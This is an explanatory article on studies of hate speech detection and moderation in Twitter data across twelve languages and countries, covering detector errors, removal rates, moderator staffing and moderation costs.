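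The Nigerian result changed most between the two versions. In the first, the NaijaHate model scored 30.9%, which was that version's best evidence for a locally trained detector. In the second, it must have scored 5% or less, because Perspective had the best score for Nigeria at 5%. Removing political hate doesn't obviously explain the drop, since the NaijaHate dataset focused on ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and religion. The new labels may matter more, or the drop may be due to chance, since there were so few hateful tweets.

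Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, a leading OpenAI model in late 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken. This time the prompt defined hate speech and told the model to treat merely offensive or political posts as harmless. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. Because it answered yes or no instead of giving a score, it has no average precision to compare with the table.

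The prompt may have contributed to the false alarms, because it counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate. The task is also very hard at this base rate, because a model that catches 80% of hateful tweets can wrongly flag only about one in 420 of the others if half its flags are to be correct. A newer model might manage that, and the GPT-5.1 result doesn't rule it out.

Testing newer models on the same tweets is difficult. Tonneau and colleagues released the first version of their data as tweet IDs only, to comply with Twitter's terms, and the 2026 study's public data also omits the text. Researchers have to retrieve the tweets themselves, and they no longer have free academic access. About a fifth of the hateful tweets in the random language samples had already disappeared by February 2023.

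### What each kind of test is good for

Random samples are the best guide to how a detector would perform in use, but studying hate with them takes a lot of annotation. At a base rate of 0.29%, annotators would have to read about 345,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones, and rare kinds of hate might still be missing from the sample.

Datasets enriched by keyword search supply those examples easily, so they are useful for training, but they are much less reliable for choosing a detector, as the Spanish reversal shows. HateCheck can reveal specific weaknesses, but a high score on it is weak evidence that a detector will work well on ordinary tweets. One English detector scored 98.7% on HateCheck and 4.2% on HateDay.

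Tonneau and colleagues say that safety and bias tests of large language models have also relied on unrepresentative benchmarks. They make the point in a sentence and don't test it, but the parallel is sensible. A benchmark made up of dangerous requests can show how often a model refuses them, but not how often it wrongly refuses ordinary users or how common dangerous requests are. Röttger has also worked on this problem as first author of IssueBench (2025), which uses millions of realistic prompts to measure bias when language models help people write about political issues.

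## Why do detectors fail, and can platforms still moderate hate in every language?

To find out why detectors do so poorly on ordinary tweets, Tonneau and colleagues examined the mistakes the best detector made in each of HateDay's twelve sets. They also asked how much human help a platform would need to use such detectors anyway, and returned to this question in 2026 with more data.

### What the detectors get wrong

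Many of the false alarms are insults. Among the 50 highest-scored tweets in each set, 32.3% on average were offensive but not hateful. In the Arabic, English, Portuguese, Kenyan and US sets, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the ranking. Insults and hate often share swear words, which probably explains the high scores.

The problem gets worse where offensive tweets far outnumber hateful ones. The French set has 2.5 offensive tweets for every hateful one, and the Portuguese set has 19. If a detector gave top scores to half of the hateful tweets and only 5% of the offensive ones, the top-scoring French tweets would include four hateful tweets for every offensive one. The top-scoring Portuguese tweets would include nearly twice as many offensive tweets as hateful ones.

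Some neutral tweets also scored highly. In one, a user asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". The detector evidently couldn't tell quoting hate from expressing it, a weakness that HateCheck had already exposed in 2020. Others, such as "emigration is a catastrophy", were a few letters away from a hateful statement. Many were replies like "illegal migrants, they say it themselves", whose meaning depends on the tweet they answer. Like the detector, the annotators saw only the text, so some of these false alarms may be hate that they couldn't confirm. Replies make up 57% of the random tweets in the language sets of the larger HateDay release, so this problem isn't rare.

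Tonneau and colleagues then looked at the hateful tweets that the best detector left out of its top 1%. Political hate was over-represented among them in 10 of the 12 sets. Gender-based hate was over-represented in 7, which is close to what chance would produce, so only the political result is clear. Detectors were better at finding religious and racial hate. The missed tweets were also more likely to be ones that only two of the three annotators had called hateful, so some of them are posts that people disagree about too.

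### Do datasets cover the wrong kinds of hate?

Detectors may miss political hate because academic datasets contain little of it. To test this, Tonneau and colleagues compared the mix of targets in the datasets with the mix in HateDay. They took the dataset mix for languages from a 2024 survey by Yu and colleagues, and they classified the datasets for individual countries themselves.

They measured how alike the two mixes were with cosine similarity, which is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the mixes have no target in common. The numbers in this example are invented:

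| Target | Share of datasets | Share of hate in country A | Share of hate in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Race | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Religion | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Cosine similarity to the datasets | | 0.57 | 0.98 |

For country A, multiplying the matching shares and adding the products gives 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.25. The length of each list is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. Dividing 0.25 by the product of the two lengths gives 0.25 / (0.65 × 0.68), or 0.57.

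Across the twelve sets, this similarity correlated strongly with the best detector's average precision (r = 0.76, p = 0.003). The amount of labelled data did not (r = −0.47, p = 0.127). English had 590,142 labelled posts and a best score of 10.1%, while French had 18,071 and a best score of 37.7%.

Tonneau and colleagues use this result to explain why Perspective did much better on Indian tweets than on American ones. Four of the five Indian datasets they found cover religious hate, which made up 41% of the hate in the Indian tweets. Political hate was among the most common kinds in the American tweets, but the English datasets, mostly from the United States, contain little of it.

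The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only twelve points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.33 to 0.93. Some of the points are also unreliable. For example, the dataset mix for Kenya comes from just two datasets. Perspective was the best detector in ten of the twelve sets, and academic datasets are at best a rough guide to the data Google trained it on. India's high base rate also raises its score, regardless of what the datasets cover.

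The larger release of HateDay allows a rough test, because its main definition doesn't count attacks on political groups as hate. If a shortage of political examples were the main reason for the low American score, that score should have improved relative to India's, but the ratio hardly changed. In the first version, the best American score was 12.3%, compared with about 18% for India after adjusting to the American base rate. In the second, it was 7%, compared with about 11%. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the labels changed in other ways too and the American set has only 52 hateful tweets, but it suggests that adding political hate to the datasets might not help as much as the correlation implies.

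### How many posts would people have to read?

No detector was accurate enough to remove posts by itself, so Tonneau and colleagues considered human-in-the-loop moderation, in which a detector picks out posts and people decide what to do with them. The main burden of this approach is S, the share of all posts that people have to read.

Recall multiplied by the number of hateful posts gives the number of hateful posts that the detector flags. Dividing this by precision gives the number of all flagged posts, because precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Dividing again by the total number of posts gives:

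S = recall × base rate / precision

Suppose that 0.7% of 100,000 posts are hateful, and that a detector catches 80% of them with a precision of 5.6%. It catches 560 of the 700 hateful posts, and moderators have to read 560 / 0.056 = 10,000 posts to find them. S is therefore 0.8 × 0.007 / 0.056, or 10%. Moderators find one hateful post in every 18 they read, compared with one in 143 if they read at random.

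Real detectors performed about this well. To catch more than 80% of hate, moderators would have had to review at least 10% of the day's tweets, or 5.1 million tweets in English. At that workload, they would have caught 70–90% of hate in most sets, but only 40% in Turkish. Reviewing 1% of tweets would have caught 20–40% of hate in most sets. Tonneau and colleagues concluded in 2025 that high moderation rates were possible only with extensive human review. They questioned whether that much review was feasible or even desirable, partly because reading hate all day can harm moderators.

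### What Twitter removed

In February 2023, five months after Twitter Day, the group queried Twitter again for every tweet in the larger release to see which were still up. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* that 144 of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples (20.4%) were gone.

Even this figure overestimates enforcement, because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Twitter had definitely acted in only 8.6% of cases, by suspending the account. After adjusting for language and some features of the tweets, hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than others, and the difference could be due to chance. Violent hate (12 of 60 tweets) disappeared about as often as other hate.

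Twitter was far more active against adult content and scams than against hate. About half of adult tweets and 56% of scam tweets had disappeared. The contrast was especially large in Turkish, where 72% of adult tweets were gone but only 23% of hateful ones. Adult content and scams often come from automated accounts, which are easier to catch, but signs of automation explained only about a quarter of the gap.

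| Set | Hateful tweets gone (%) | Suspension rate, users who posted hate (%) | Suspension rate, other users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 12.1 | 10.6 |
| Indonesian | 24.3 | 16.7 | 5.3 |
| Turkish | 23.2 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Arabic | 22.4 | 12.0 | 27.3 |
| French | 19.9 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Spanish | 17.5 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| German | 16.2 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 9.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| India | 19.2 | 11.8 | 3.0 |
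| United States | 15.4 | 9.6 | 3.8 |
| Kenya | 10.2 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Nigeria | 7.8 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The first column is a poor measure of how hard Twitter worked against hate in each language. Arabic looks better than German in it, even though Twitter suspended Arabic-language users who posted hate less than half as often as it suspended other Arabic-language users.

Tonneau and colleagues found no significant difference between languages in how much being hateful raised a tweet's chance of removal (p = 0.15). They acknowledge that this test is weak, because with 30 to 180 hateful tweets per language it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 18 to 26 percentage points. Twitter may well have enforced its rules unequally without the test detecting it. The evidence that enforcement was low overall is much stronger.

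### Would more moderators solve the problem?

In 2025, Tonneau and colleagues stressed how badly detectors perform. Detectors had not become much better by 2026, even with GPT-5.1 among them, but the 2026 abstract ends with "Persistent hate reflects resource allocation, not technical limits."

A weak detector can still help moderators decide which tweets to review first. In the new data, about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 0.29% of 100,000 tweets were hateful, the 3,200 with the highest scores would include about 145 hateful ones. A platform that removed all 3,200 would mostly delete harmless posts, but a moderator who started with them would find hate about 16 times faster than by reading at random.

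The group also measured success by the share of exposure prevented rather than the share of hateful tweets caught. They had no view counts, so they used likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes as a proxy. About two thirds of hateful tweets got no such engagement, and the top 11% got 80% of it. Moderators can therefore prevent much of the exposure without finding most hateful tweets.

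They simulated this kind of moderation for each language as follows:

1. The best detector scores every tweet, and the simulation multiplies the score by the logarithm of one plus the tweet's early engagement.
2. Moderators read from the top of the list. Each reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three people read every tweet, so each moderator adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day.
3. Every hateful tweet that they review counts as removed before it gets any further exposure.

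The group took the number of moderators from counts that X (formerly Twitter) published in late 2023. They assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate, based on X's later figures. With this staffing, moderation prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate on average across six languages (X gave no counts for Indonesian or Turkish). It reduced exposure meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

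The English result depends heavily on having three reviewers per tweet. The group's cost figures imply that preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would take about 1,130 moderators with three reviewers per tweet, but only about 380 with one. X had 27 moderators per million daily English posts, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*. At about 51 million English tweets a day, that is roughly 1,400 moderators, of whom about 430 would work on hate. With one reviewer per tweet, X's English staffing might have been nearly sufficient, allowing for days off. Tripling capacity would make much less difference in languages where capacity is near zero.

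### How platforms divide moderators between languages

Very large platforms publish the staffing counts because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains. Tonneau and researchers in Oxford, Copenhagen and the United States used these reports in a separate study, *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, which a conference accepted in March 2026.

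They divided the number of moderators in each language by the amount of content in that language, using Twitter Day for X and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. Relative to content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube, but only 7.5% as many on X. They also estimated that 16 million X users in the EU had no moderators for their national language.

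This fits the simulation's results for the same three languages, but the two studies are not independent because both rely on X's reports. The reports cover X's service in the EU, so they may leave out moderators working in Arabic or Portuguese elsewhere. But X's ratio is so low that only a very large omission would close the gap.

### What it would cost

Tonneau and colleagues estimated the reviewer wages needed to prevent 80% of exposure to hate speech and compared them with Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. Moderating English would cost about 1.3% of revenue, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 1.7%. Moderating all eight languages would cost 7.9%, or about $400 million a year. With one reviewer per tweet, the costs fall to 0.4% and 2.6%. These estimates exclude management, training and equipment, so the full cost would be higher.

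The estimates for single languages are rough. Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets should cost less than finding 80% of them, and it does for all eight languages combined (7.9% of revenue compared with 16.6%). In German, however, preventing exposure costs more ($21 million compared with $14 million), probably because a few popular tweets have a large effect on the result.

The costs also cast doubt on the claim that technical limits are not the problem. Moderating English, French and German would together cost about 2.1% of revenue, while the other five languages would cost 5.8%, even though the group assumed much lower wages for them ($4.53 an hour for Arabic). Arabic has about a quarter as many tweets as English but would need at least nine times as many moderators, mainly because detectors are so poor at ranking Arabic hate. More money can make up for a weak detector, but a better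 detector would greatly reduce the amount needed. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) likewise blames a lack of investment in less profitable markets, and also argues that language models designed around English handle many other languages badly.

Tonneau and colleagues call moderation financially feasible because it would cost less than the largest fines regulators can impose. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover, well above the 1.3% that moderating English would cost. Moderating all eight languages would cost 7.9%, which exceeds the EU's maximum fine of 6%, although no single regulator governs all that content. But the threat of large fines may not be enough. In 2022 Germany could already fine platforms up to €50 million for systematically failing to remove illegal content, yet hate in German was no more likely to disappear than hate in other languages. The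 group suggests this was because Germany had used its fines to punish reporting and procedural failures instead.

### Private detectors and a change of owner

Platforms have their own detectors, user reports and information about each user's history, and these may well work better than anything the group could test. Platforms' public reports don't show whether they do. According to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), most platforms reported near-perfect performance for their automated moderation, with some exceptions on recall, and only four gave figures by language. Near-perfect accuracy would be weak evidence that a detector catches hate, since a detector that never flags anything is right 99.7% of the time when 0.29% of content is hateful.

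Better private detectors would weaken the pessimistic 2025 conclusion but strengthen the 2026 conclusion. If Twitter had a better detector than Perspective, it could have found hate for less than the simulation assumes, yet about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online after five months.

The data also cover only one day, and Elon Musk bought Twitter about a month later. The new management reinstated some suspended accounts, but the group found only 31 of these users in its data, and none had posted a tweet labelled as hateful. Every hateful tweet still online in February had also stayed online through the old team's last month. The low removal rate is therefore hard to blame on the new owner alone, although the data don't show how X moderates hate today. An earlier study by Jiménez-Durán, which Tonneau and colleagues cite, found an even lower rate in 2020, when 3.6% of hateful English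 tweets were gone after a month.

### Would stricter enforcement threaten free speech?

Stricter enforcement could also remove legitimate speech, especially about politics. Meta gave a similar reason for its January 2025 policy change in a post called "More speech and fewer mistakes". The worry is justified for fully automated removal, because at the 5.6% precision in the earlier example, a platform would delete about 17 non-hateful posts for every hateful one.

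Tonneau and colleagues reply that cutting human review makes this worse, because it leaves the decisions to detectors that make more mistakes. They recommend several independent reviewers for each post, and suggest that platforms could show hateful posts to fewer people instead of deleting them. These proposals are sensible, but the simulation doesn't test them. It measures the exposure to hate that moderators prevent and leaves out any legitimate posts they remove by mistake. Such mistakes could be common, since the group's trained annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

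Moderation also depends on how hate is defined. In 2025, the group called for better detection of political hate, but warned that platforms must distinguish it from political criticism and that governments can misuse hate speech laws for censorship. The 2026 cost estimates avoid much of this difficulty by leaving out political hate, so they don't show what it would cost to moderate attacks like "Greens are vermin".

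Focusing moderation on the most severe posts would probably be less controversial. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed invented posts to 2,622 people in Germany and the United States, whose judgements depended mainly on the type of message and its severity. Opinion may differ in India or Nigeria, which the survey did not cover.
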